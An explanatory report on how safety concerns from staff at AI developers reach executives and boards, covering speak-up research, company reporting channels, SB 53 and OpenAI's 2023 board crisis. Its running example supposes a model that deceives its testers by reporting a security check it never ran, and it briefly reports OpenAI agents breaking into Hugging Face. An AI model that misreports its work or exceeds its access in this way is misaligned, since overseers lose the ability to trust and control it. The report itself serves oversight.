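# How employees' safety concerns reach and influence the leaders of AI companies

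## What it means to raise a safety concern inside an AI company

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each employs people who test new models for dangerous behaviour before release. These employees often learn of a problem before the executives who decide what happens to the model. A safety concern is an employee's belief that a model, or the way the company trains, guards or sells it, could do serious harm. Organisational researchers have studied for decades how such concerns reach senior managers and what makes those managers act, but they have done so in other industries. No published study appears to have tested their findings on executives at an AI developer, so the findings apply here only by analogy.

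Suppose an evaluator, whose job is to find out what a model can and will do, discovers two weeks before a launch that the new model deceives its testers. It reports that it has finished a security check, but the logs show that it never ran one. She isn't sure whether this is a quirk of a few test prompts or undermines every reassuring result in the safety report, since a model that deceives testers can also use deception to pass their tests. She could raise this concern in several ways, and researchers have a name for each, although the names overlap.

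### From a word with the manager to a public letter

An evaluator who is concerned about a test result starts by telling her manager. *Employee Voice and Silence* (Morrison, 2014) calls this upward voice, which means voluntarily bringing a suggestion, concern or problem to someone higher up. Withholding it is employee silence. Filing the test result is part of the evaluator's job, so voice begins only when she adds that the launch should wait. A company can therefore have a complete record of its test results and still have a silence problem, if employees log the results without telling leaders what they mean.

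The manager sympathises and does nothing, so the evaluator spends a week building a case for the executives. This is issue selling, a deliberate effort by people below the top to win executives' attention and resources for an issue. *Selling Issues to Top Management* (Dutton and Ashford, 1993), the usual starting point on the subject, starts from the fact that senior managers cannot attend to everything, so what they take up depends partly on which issues people below them raise, and how. A seller has to choose the packaging (what kind of problem to present it as, and which other problems to group it with) and the process (alone or with allies, in private or in a meeting, through official channels or around them). The evaluator could present her finding as a legal exposure or as a breach of the company's mission, and she could take the security team along or go by herself. She also risks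 some of her credibility, because her next warning will count for less if the deception does turn out to be a quirk.

Dutton and Ashford wrote a theoretical paper. They drew on earlier work about impression management, upward influence and how social problems win public attention, and offered propositions for others to test. Ashford later worked with David Mayer on experiments that compared moral with business language. Dutton and Ashford also had middle managers in mind, who have staff, budgets and regular access to top leaders. An evaluator may have none of these, even if she knows more about the model than anyone else in the meeting.

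If the case fails, or if she doesn't trust the people who would hear it, she can write to the board. This is internal escalation, which means taking a concern to a higher authority in the same company after, or instead of, telling one's manager. Unlike issue selling, escalation is defined only by where the message goes, so a two-line email to a director counts even if it makes little attempt to persuade.

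Contacting a regulator is whistleblowing, the most contested of these terms. Broadly, it means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation, so the email to the board is whistleblowing too. Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting* separates the two, preferring "internal reporting" for concerns raised within the organisation, and says this is what the great majority of employees do first. Morrison's second *Employee Voice and Silence* (2022), which covers 158 papers published from 2014 to 2021, treats voice as informal, discretionary and upward, and excludes external whistleblowing. De Maria's *Whistleblowers and Organizational Protesters* includes suffering for the disclosure in the definition of a whistleblower.

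Many definitions of whistleblowing require a practice that is illegal, immoral or illegitimate. The evaluator has found a dangerous model, but nobody has done anything wrong yet. That would change if the company launched the model anyway or hid the result. A channel that accepts only reports of misconduct could reject her warning when it is easiest to act on. This report therefore uses "whistleblowing" to cover warnings about danger as well as reports of wrongdoing.

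Last, she can sign a public letter with colleagues. This is employee activism, which an article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review defines as coordinated action by employees on a societal problem connected to their company. De Maria similarly treats whistleblowing as individual and protest as collective, and either can happen inside or outside the company. The Stanford Social Innovation Review article places activist tactics on a range from persuasion to disruption, with issue selling near the persuasion end and sabotage at the other. It reports that activists much more often choose the quieter tactics, which they consider less risky and more effective. So if the evaluator and five colleagues agree to press the same case on the same executives, they are both selling an issue and engaging in activism.

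### Insider social change agents

Partly because of this overlap, Heucher, Alt and colleagues (2024) later tried to join the literatures. Their review, *Catalyzing action on social and environmental challenges*, covers research on what they call insider social change agents, employees who push their company to act on a social or environmental problem. It draws on 409 articles from five fields, according to the Erb Institute's *Insider social change agents can spur action on urgent societal issues*. Two of the fields are issue selling and employee activism. The other three are tempered radicalism (people who want to succeed in an organisation while pressing for values it doesn't share), micro-corporate social responsibility (a company's social policies studied through its individual employees) and social intrapreneurship (staff who start socially useful ventures inside the firm).

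Heucher and colleagues describe all such efforts using the same elements: the person, the issue, the place, the activities and the outcomes. For the evaluator, the person is a specialist with influence over tests but little over launch dates, and the place is a company two weeks from a launch. The scheme is useful mainly as a reminder that the outcome depends on more than the quality of her memo. The same memo could succeed at another company, or at the same company three months earlier.

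Drawing on the review, Alt (2024) advises in *Driving change from within* that the effort has to make sense within the business, though real change may mean redefining what counts as a business case. Alt also advises insiders to hold to their values without moralising, and to work through networks and avoid heroics. According to *No job title required* (Alt, Heucher and Soderstrom, 2026), the people best placed to start a lasting change are often ordinary staff. Alt (2024) acknowledges that most studies describe important but isolated small victories, and that researchers know much less about how these victories add up or about the colleagues who set out to block them.

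The account by Heucher and colleagues only partly fits an AI developer. They have in mind purposes distinct from the company's core strategy, such as climate action at a clothing firm. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity, so an evaluator there can claim that her concern is the core strategy, which ought to help her. But she has only two weeks to influence a single launch, while a sustainability manager can collect small victories for years, and harm done in the first days after a release can't be undone.

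### Who can act on the warning

Persuading a colleague of a safety concern helps only if that colleague has the authority to act on it. A research lead can typically rerun the tests or assign people to work on the fault, but more senior people decide whether to launch. Under OpenAI's written process, the Safety Advisory Group, a cross-functional group of company leaders, oversees the company's *Preparedness Framework* and recommends safeguards. The document is a safety framework, which is a developer's published set of rules on which test results or capabilities require which safeguards before work continues. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership's decisions. The committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and its remit covers all of OpenAI, including the commercial company. Anthropic and Google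 DeepMind may divide the work differently.

The directors must also meet a different standard from ordinary company directors. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, points to a condition that the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured when they let OpenAI restructure, which requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not stockholders' financial interests. If that holds in practice, the evaluator needs to write separate memos for the chief executive and the board, because an argument about lost revenue might well persuade the chief executive, but the board isn't supposed to consider it.

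The company's response depends largely on whether her finding meets a written threshold. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. Of these categories, loss of control is the closest match for a model that deceives its testers. But a few dozen strange transcripts may not meet any threshold, in which case the outcome depends on the judgement of whoever reads them.

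What an evaluator asks for also matters. The mildest request is a delay. She could also ask for added safeguards, such as closer monitoring or narrower access. OpenAI made this kind of decision in September 2026, when it concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and therefore needed stronger protections (*Path to Astra*). Safeguards can also start long before a launch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes containing models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research and monitoring their behaviour closely once the company uses them internally. An evaluator could go further and ask the company to stop a training run or cancel a release. Executives will presumably want stronger evidence for more disruptive decisions, so an evaluator with a worrying but ambiguous result may do better to ask for two more weeks of testing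 than for a cancellation.

### Heard, heeded, or written into the rules

An evaluator's warning can have three different results, which people often confuse. The company may *hear* the concern, meaning that an executive reads the memo, calls a meeting, and perhaps thanks the evaluator. It may *change the decision* and do something with the model in question that it would not otherwise have done. Or it may *change the rules for later decisions*, for example by requiring an outside team to repeat the tests whenever a model deceives its testers, so that the next evaluator doesn't have to win the same argument.

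The Stanford Social Innovation Review article describes cases from other industries that show how employees can be heard without getting the change they want. In 2018, about 20,000 Google employees walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment. Google plainly heard them, but it then changed its employee handbook to discourage future activism, and 45 employees documented retaliation.

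A group of Nike managers informally surveyed their coworkers about the workplace climate in the same year. The results supported complaints of sexism and racism, and executives felt compelled to open a formal investigation. Nike replaced senior people and changed its policies for reporting and handling bias, so the managers got all three results. Amazon's case is harder to classify. After employees filed a shareholder resolution on climate change in 2019, the company pledged to eliminate its carbon emissions by 2040. The pledge is a decision of a sort, but with the deadline two decades away, for some years employees can't easily tell it from a polite hearing. Suspicion is reasonable because, as the Erb Institute notes, 95 percent of S&P 500 companies have publicly committed to positive social change, while researchers find most of the resulting efforts symbolic and only loosely tied to core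 operations.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) gives an example of an AI developer changing its rules. OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after its own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Astra had neared the critical cyber threshold. The new monitoring has a compute overhead of about 20%, which a company wouldn't usually accept for a symbolic change. Still, a new rule can arrive too late for the model that prompted it, so the evaluator's concern may fail to change that model's launch but influence the next one.

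### Why influence is hard to establish

If the launch slips by a month, outsiders can almost never tell whether the evaluator caused the delay, because they would have to know what the executives would have done without her.

The public record is a poor guide because a warning that works leaves little trace. The company fixes the model, the memo stays confidential, and journalists have nothing to report. Warnings that fail are more likely to become public. In the usual sequence, according to Ethical Systems, an organisation punishes or discourages internal reports, the bad practice gets worse, and eventually someone with a troubled conscience goes to the press or a government agency. Anyone who counts published cases will therefore probably underestimate quiet persuasion. Insider accounts are also hard to check when their sources are anonymous. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased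 AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), for example, relies on more than two dozen anonymous sources.

When a company does what its employees asked for, its executives may have been moving that way already. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that researchers and other employees at OpenAI say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an independent auditing bill in California, but its spokesperson credits "what we're seeing in our own technology". People close to the AI companies told Curi that executives were adapting to a political backlash and to scrutiny after safety incidents, and had come to see some regulation as inevitable.

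These accounts are compatible. Employees may well have been the ones who showed executives what the technology was doing. But each party has a reason to prefer its own version, since staff want to believe that speaking up works and a company would rather appear prudent than pressured. The same doubt applies to another episode in Curi's report, in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give a further $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. The researchers may have influenced him, but the order of events also fits several other explanations.

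Dates would help show whether a concern influenced a decision. If minutes showed that the executives approved the launch on Monday, received the evaluator's memo on Tuesday and postponed the launch on Wednesday for the reason she gave, that would be strong evidence that she influenced them, unless somebody else had sent them the same finding that morning.

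## The routes from an employee to the executives and the board

The company's rules largely determine who receives the evaluator's warning about the deceptive model, whether that person may drop it, whether she hears back, and whether an executive she accuses can obstruct it. Suppose she works at OpenAI, since it publishes an unusually full account of its reporting routes.

### The manager and the safety committee

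OpenAI (2026) sets out the routes in its *Raising Concerns Policy*, dated 12 January. OpenAI encourages employees to raise safety concerns first in ordinary working conversations about research, launches and safety, on the grounds that judging these concerns takes a lot of context. That seems right, because a compliance officer who reads a log in which a model claims to have run a security check can't tell whether the claim is a one-off or part of a pattern, and the evaluator's manager perhaps can. OpenAI expects managers to listen and to pass issues on promptly but gives them no deadline, so a busy manager can block this route. The evaluator can take the concern further without the manager's permission.

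Her test results also go up through the Safety Advisory Group's launch review. Under the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI has since begun to rewrite, leadership can decide without waiting for the group, so the group can't stall a launch by withholding its advice. The board can reverse leadership's decisions. That version also lets any employee ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive material. This may be the most useful right in the document for the evaluator because she can check whether the summary includes her finding, though the group doesn't have to reply to her.

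### The anonymous hotline

To report anonymously, she can use the Integrity Line, a 24-hour hotline that OpenAI introduced in April 2024. When current and former employees asked that June for a right to warn the public, the company pointed to the hotline and to its board's safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). OpenAI's Compliance team runs the line and can exchange messages with her without learning who she is, and the company says it cannot access metadata that would identify her. But if only three people have seen the logs, the content of her report may identify her anyway.

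OpenAI defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers, third parties or society. That definition covers the evaluator's finding even before a launch.

Compliance then works with subject-matter experts to try to determine whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with sufficient information. If so, it can close the case; if not, it can escalate to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. So if the leadership has read her transcripts and decided to launch anyway, Compliance can close the case without anyone outside the original decision judging whether she was right. OpenAI says that this review is not a formal investigation. She will hear when it is over and learn as much about the outcome as Compliance considers appropriate.

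Reports of misconduct are handled more quickly and formally than safety concerns, with an acknowledgement, an investigator and a target date. OpenAI counts an intentional breach of its AI safety policies as misconduct, but it treats a dangerous model that nobody has lied about as only a safety concern. The evaluator therefore has a reason to waste part of the two weeks before a launch looking for someone to blame.

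The protection against an accused executive is uneven in the same way. OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns a misconduct report, and may notify the board's Audit Committee of serious allegations. It describes no such check for safety concerns, so an executive who pushed for a launch could be among the "senior leadership" to whom Compliance escalates a concern about it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised OpenAI's earlier arrangement because reports went through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. Putting Compliance in charge resolves this problem only if Compliance is independent of those lawyers, and OpenAI does not state in the policy whom Compliance reports to.

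In its analysis of OpenAI's policy, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, argues that internal policies don't by themselves give employees rights they can enforce in court. Employees have to look to legislation for those rights.

### The internal channel in California's SB 53

The California Legislature's act *Artificial intelligence models*, usually known as SB 53, took effect at the start of 2026. It applies to frontier developers, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a broad-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (counting affiliates), must provide an internal reporting channel.

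Such a company must let a covered employee report anonymously if she believes in good faith that its activities present a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the act's transparency rules. The company must then update her every month on the status of its investigation and on what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors.

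If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company's duty to share doesn't apply to that person, though the wording doesn't expressly forbid the company from briefing them. The exception depends on an allegation of wrongdoing, so an executive who has only made a decision she thinks reckless still gets the briefing. The main benefit is that the other officers and directors must get it too, so an accused executive cannot lawfully keep the report from the rest of the board.

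A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The evaluator clearly qualifies, but a product engineer who happens to find the same logs may not. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls the boundary ambiguous. According to LawAI, all employees are protected when they report violations of the act, but only covered employees are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. Legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections during drafting, according to the California Legislature's bill analysis. OpenAI's policy covers contractors and interns, but it has only the force of a company policy.

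The harder question for the evaluator is whether her finding is big enough. A catastrophic risk under the act is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things in that incident:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
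- carried out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A model that fakes a security check falls short of this, although she could argue that it could lead to the last item. She needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but the act protects her from retaliation only if she has "reasonable cause to believe", which is presumably a stricter test. The act treats a model's deception of its developer to subvert the developer's controls as a critical safety incident only if it happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Her report should therefore say whether the model lied during routine work or in a deception test.

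The act's timetable is poorly suited to launch decisions. An employee who reports a concern two weeks before a launch may wait four weeks for the first update, and the directors may not see her report for three months. The company must describe what it did in response, but the act doesn't require it to delay anything. The act's civil penalties of up to $1 million cover unpublished documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the company's own safety framework. They don't cover a missing or useless reporting channel, although an employee who wins a case over a breach of the channel rules can recover legal fees.

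SB 53 improves on OpenAI's procedure for safety concerns in a few respects. OpenAI's policy doesn't mention monthly updates, for example, though the company may handle reports that qualify under SB 53 by a separate procedure.

| | OpenAI: misconduct | OpenAI: AI safety concern | SB 53 minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reply | Aims for 2 business days | No date given | No separate duty |
| Updates | Normally within 30 days, and at the close | When the review ends | Monthly |
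| Conflict-of-interest check | Before assignment | None described | None, but no duty to brief the accused |
| Who decides the outcome | Investigator, with "the appropriate manager" | Compliance with experts, unless it escalates | Left to the company |
| Does the board see it? | Audit Committee, if serious | Safety and Security Committee, if Compliance escalates | At least quarterly |

### Anthropic's designated officer

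At Anthropic, the evaluator's report would go by default to one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety framework. That framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), reached version 3.4 in July 2026. Employees can report suspected breaches of it through NAVEX, an outside reporting service. The reporter gets a random password for logging in later to add information and read replies. According to AIWI's summary of the procedure, written when Anthropic first published it, research partners and evaluation organisations also seem to be able to use it, along with employees and directors. Anthropic posted an updated version of the procedure in March 2026.

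In version 2 of its framework, from October 2024, Anthropic promised a way to send reports about the officer's own conduct to one or more directors, and said the officer would regularly brief the board on substantial cases. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, took the post that month. An officer like Kaplan has the expertise to understand the evidence and the power to act on it, and a compliance team would probably have neither. But under version 2, the officer and the chief executive together made the final decision on whether safeguards were good enough to deploy a model, so much of what an evaluator might complain about would be the officer's own work, even if it involved no misconduct.

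The procedure also covers less than OpenAI's. It deals with noncompliance, and Anthropic leaves law-breaking and other misconduct to policies that AIWI described as not yet public. If the deceptive model meets no threshold and the company has fully followed its framework, there is no breach to report, and the employee would have to use another channel. The fewer firm promises a safety framework contains, the more concerns fall outside the procedure. The company's Transparency Hub lists three main channels for AI safety concerns, with confidentiality protections, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025).

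### xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Outsiders know less about the other developers. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index, asked them whether they had a whistleblowing policy for staff working on frontier AI and whether it was public. OpenAI linked to its policy, Anthropic and xAI said theirs were not public (Anthropic's noncompliance procedure came out later), and the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, 2025). When asked that July why it kept its policy private, xAI had replied only that the policy applied to xAI employees (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Survey Responses 01*, 2025).

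Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, internal councils review a model that reaches an alert threshold. This gives test results a route upward, but not an employee's objection to how her colleagues have interpreted them. She would probably have to raise that through Google's general code of conduct and helpline, which serve the whole company. Meta, which did not answer the institute's survey, has a similar general code. A helpline built for bribery and harassment might handle a warning about model deception well, but no public information shows who would assess it. All three companies presumably must provide the SB 53 channel to their covered staff in California, regardless of what they publish.

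### Whether employees know and trust the channels

No developer appears to have published how many safety concerns its channels receive or how many of those concerns changed a decision. The available evidence is a handful of interviews and surveys, none of it strong.

The most direct evidence comes from interviews with current and former insiders at frontier AI companies. In *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal to developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, AIWI and its allies report that many of these insiders don't know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. One felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedure. Another thought a formal report was more likely to bring subtle consequences than dismissal. These accounts help describe the problem, but a campaign's interviews can't establish how common it is.

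A survey by AIWI and Coventry University might provide better evidence. It asks staff at six developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI and xAI) what they know about raising concerns, what holds them back and which channels they would use. AIWI plans to publish a report, but had posted no results by June 2026. AIWI won't compare companies, and respondents don't have to name their employer, so even if many people respond, the results may not show whether staff trust OpenAI's hotline more than Anthropic's officer.

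*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. This seems to be weak evidence of how much employees trust the channels for raising safety concerns, because the question combines safety concerns with concerns about capability and accuracy, and someone who says nothing in a meeting may well tell her manager afterwards.

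AIWI has also collected 6 named and 16 anonymous cases in which insiders raised concerns about AI companies. AIWI reports that in most of them, the person first raised the concern internally and went outside the company after that failed. Like other published cases, these leave out concerns that companies resolved quietly, so they can't show how often internal channels work.

Official figures will start in 2027, when California's Attorney General must produce the first yearly, anonymised summary of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. The figures won't include reports that stay inside a company.

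### Going to the board: OpenAI in November 2023

The evaluator could also bypass these routes and email a director. Events at OpenAI in November 2023 tested its board's power, in circumstances far more favourable to the person complaining than hers would be.

The board then had six members: chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and independent directors Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Four votes were enough to remove Altman. No investor had a vote, not even Microsoft, which had committed billions of dollars.

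Sutskever testified in October 2025, in a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the independent directors had asked him for material on Altman and that he wrote them a 52-page memo. In it he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He sent the memo only to the independent directors, as a disappearing email, because he thought that if Altman heard of it, Altman would find a way to make the problem vanish. Sutskever had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, and had waited for a board whose majority was not obviously friendly to Altman. Much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and he had not checked all of it with the people concerned.

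When OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, their complaint was about his candour more than any specific technical danger. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, concluded that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. But Helen Toner, one of those directors, said in a 2024 interview that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the complaint about candour is hard to separate from concerns about safety, because directors can't supervise safety processes if they can't rely on what they are told about them.

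Altman's removal lasted five days. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many of them also had equity at stake. OpenAI announced a deal for Altman's return late on 21 November. Of the four directors who had voted him out, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

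The directors had the legal authority to make the decision, and the review agreed that they had acted within their discretion. But legal control of a company is of little use if all its staff can leave for its main investor. The directors needed employees to accept the decision, and had given them almost no explanation for it. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

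Secrecy explains part of both the success and the failure. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman so that Altman couldn't block it. But the secrecy also meant that nobody tested the evidence against Altman's reply, and that the directors couldn't prepare employees or Microsoft for what was coming. A report that bypasses an executive needs to be checked some other way, which is roughly the purpose of a conflict-of-interest rule and an independent investigator. When OpenAI's new board published the review's findings, it announced an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, which opened the following month.

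It is debatable how far this applies to the evaluator. Sutskever was a co-founder with a board seat, and he still lost. But the evaluator isn't asking anyone to dismiss the chief executive. Employees who would resign over Altman's removal would hardly resign over two more weeks of testing, so a board may be able to order a delay even when it can't change the leadership. The 2023 case is good evidence about a board's power to change the leadership, but weak evidence about its power to order a delay.

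### Contact with directors in 2026

A more recent dispute concerns researchers who did have access to the board. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, after allegations that they had shared information with an outside safety organisation. In the researchers' account, they dealt with outside groups in coordination with board members and senior executives, as Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports. Balesni said he had worked with both to broker a commitment between companies to keep AI reasoning comprehensible, according to Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*. (Koch founded AIWI and is hardly neutral.)

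OpenAI denies that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. In a statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. They did not say what the further breach was, so outsiders can't judge who is right.

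Even by the researchers' account, a director's encouragement did not amount to permission. Directors exercise their authority as a board, so one who welcomes a researcher's work can't necessarily protect the researcher from managers who object to it. SB 53 may not protect disclosures to a private safety organisation either, since such organisations are not among the recipients it lists: the Attorney General, federal authorities, someone with authority over the employee, and covered colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the problem. An evaluator who wants to show her transcripts to outside experts would be wise to get written approval first.

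The three researchers addressed their open letter to OpenAI's directors, the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the company's Mission Advisory Council. OpenAI's research leaders publicly agreed with them that it should remain possible to monitor frontier models, but stood by the dismissals.

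## Why employees stay silent and leaders discount warnings

Even at a company with a good reporting channel, an employee may decide not to send a warning, or the executive who reads it may give it too little weight. Organisational psychologists have studied both problems, mostly among restaurant staff, oil-company employees and university students. Their findings probably broadly apply to AI companies, where people also have bosses and careers, but the effects may be stronger or weaker.

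### What keeps employees quiet

Many employees say they keep quiet because they fear retaliation. Dismissal is the most visible kind, but smaller penalties are probably more common and are harder to prove. The evaluator's manager could give her a lower rating, or stop inviting her to launch meetings, without mentioning her report. Ethan Burris, a management researcher, ran three experiments on how people respond to employees who speak up. His research suggests that employees have some reason to fear repercussions, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Companies that quiet employee opinions alienate workers* (2009).

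An employee who isn't afraid to speak up may still think it is pointless. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP) points to some evidence that this sense of futility is more common than fear and that it can lead people to quit. Fear and futility need different remedies. An anonymous hotline makes reporting safer, but an evaluator who saw executives thank a colleague for his memo and then launch on schedule still has little reason to write her own.

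Employees also follow rules about speaking up that nobody has taught them. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, studied these unspoken beliefs, which lead people to see some kinds of speaking up as dangerous or improper. They began with interviews at a large corporation, where people held back even suggestions meant to help the company, and then used a survey to check whether the beliefs were common elsewhere. Across four studies they identified five beliefs:

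- the boss identifies with the thing you want to criticise;
- you need solid data or a solution before you speak;
- you shouldn't go over the boss's head;
- you shouldn't embarrass the boss in public;
- speaking up will hurt your career.

The five beliefs added significantly to the researchers' ability to explain silence, according to *Implicit voice theories* (2012), From the pages' blog summary of the paper.

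The evaluator could break most of these rules in one meeting. If she objects at the launch review, she criticises a model that the research lead spent a year training, and she does it in front of his superiors. Her evidence is a few dozen transcripts, and she has no fix to offer. The rule about solid data probably harms safety work most. Good evidence about a rare behaviour can take weeks to gather, so an evaluator who waits until she is sure may report it only after the launch.

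Employees who stay silent don't necessarily feel afraid. Detert and Edmondson, quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, write that "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place". Some employees hold back even when their managers have done nothing to discourage them. An executive who sincerely says "my door is always open" may therefore hear very few concerns and conclude that employees have few.

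Morrison found in her second review that the number of publications on the subject had grown roughly tenfold since her first. But she confined the review to informal voice, so it is a better guide to whether an evaluator will speak up in a meeting than to whether she will file a report through a hotline. Evaluators also differ from most of the employees in this research because their employer pays them to find faults. That may make reporting bad news feel less out of place, though recommending a delay to the launch may still feel difficult.

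### Why managers mark down the people who challenge them

In *The risks and rewards of speaking up* (2012), Burris compared challenging voice, which seeks to change a policy or practice, with supportive voice, which defends one. According to the Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication*, he first collected data from 281 store managers and their supervisors at 281 restaurants, measuring which kind of voice employees used and how well they were thought to perform. He then ran two experiments. Managers saw people who spoke up in more challenging ways as worse performers and endorsed their ideas less. These effects occurred through perceived loyalty and perceived threat, though the two worked in different ways.

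The experiments matter because the restaurant data alone might only show that weak performers complain more. The result is discouraging for the evaluator, because asking executives to delay a launch is a challenge by Burris's definition. Asking them to follow the company's own safety framework is arguably supportive, although an executive who badly wants to launch may see that as a challenge too.

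Her message is also what researchers call prohibitive voice, which warns of harm, as opposed to promotive voice, which points out an opportunity. Listeners can take either as a challenge (MacMillan et al., 2020). A good relationship with her boss may not help. Researchers who studied both employees and their managers found, contrary to their expectations, that employees who felt they had a strong relationship with their leader were no more likely to raise a concern, and leaders were no more receptive to employees they felt close to, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee-manager relationships*. Perhaps people with a good relationship have more to lose by spoiling it.

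Some managers avoid bad news because they doubt their own ability. *Managing to Stay in the Dark* (Fast, Burris and Bartel, 2014) tested this at a multinational oil and gas company. Managers who felt less able to meet the demands of their role asked for input less often, and their employees spoke up less. In a follow-up experiment, participants who were made to feel less competent as managers sought less input, gave a worse evaluation to an employee who spoke up, and were less willing to carry out the employee's suggestion. Ego defensiveness, the need to protect their view of themselves, mediated these effects.

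An executive at an AI developer may have come from sales or product design, or may have stopped doing research before the current testing methods existed. If an evaluator opens with twenty minutes of technical detail to establish her credentials, she may make the executive feel less competent and so less willing to listen.

### Power and the experts it discounts

The most striking experiments on how receptive leaders are to advice are also the hardest to trust. In *Power, competitiveness, and advice taking*, Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012) had students write a few sentences about a time when they had power over someone, or when someone had power over them. Control participants in two of the experiments wrote about a trip to the supermarket. Before the writing task, the students estimated something, such as the weight of a person in a photograph. Afterwards, they estimated it again, this time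 with access to an adviser's estimate. They earned money for accurate answers.

The researchers measured how far each student moved towards the adviser:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, sees an adviser's guess of 170 and settles on 155 has given the advice a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely. If both people know the same amount, averaging their guesses should work best, which means a weight of 0.5.

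In the first experiment, students who had recalled having power ignored the advice completely on 65.6% of their judgements, compared with 34.2% in the control group. The next two experiments varied how good the adviser was.

| Experiment | Adviser | Advice ignored, high power | Advice ignored, low power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (107 students) | Ability unknown | 65.6% | 25.7% |
| 2 (132 students) | Inexperienced | 67.7% | 23.3% |
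| 2 | Experienced | 75.5% | 9.4% |
| 3 (199 students) | Average performer | 53.3% | 31.0% |
| 3 | Top 5% of performers | 56.0% | 6.7% |

Students who felt powerless paid much more attention to a good adviser than to a mediocre one, while those who felt powerful ignored both at about the same rate. Tost and colleagues argue that an expert threatens powerful people's standing, so they feel competitive, which makes them more confident and therefore less inclined to listen. The third experiment supports this explanation. Powerful students reported feeling more competitive than powerless ones when the adviser was an expert (5.70 against 4.32 on a seven-point scale), but there was no clear difference when the adviser was average. In a fourth experiment, powerful participants who were led to feel cooperative towards their advisers gave more weight to experts than to novices.

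The theory closely fits an evaluator's situation, since she is an expert bringing advice that an executive may not have asked for. But deciding on a launch is very different from guessing a stranger's weight, where a student who ignored good advice lost a dollar. An executive who ignores a correct warning could lose customers or cause a disaster. The effects also look implausibly large for a few sentences of writing. In the second experiment, the average weight of advice was 0.63 among students who felt powerless and 0.14 among those who felt powerful.

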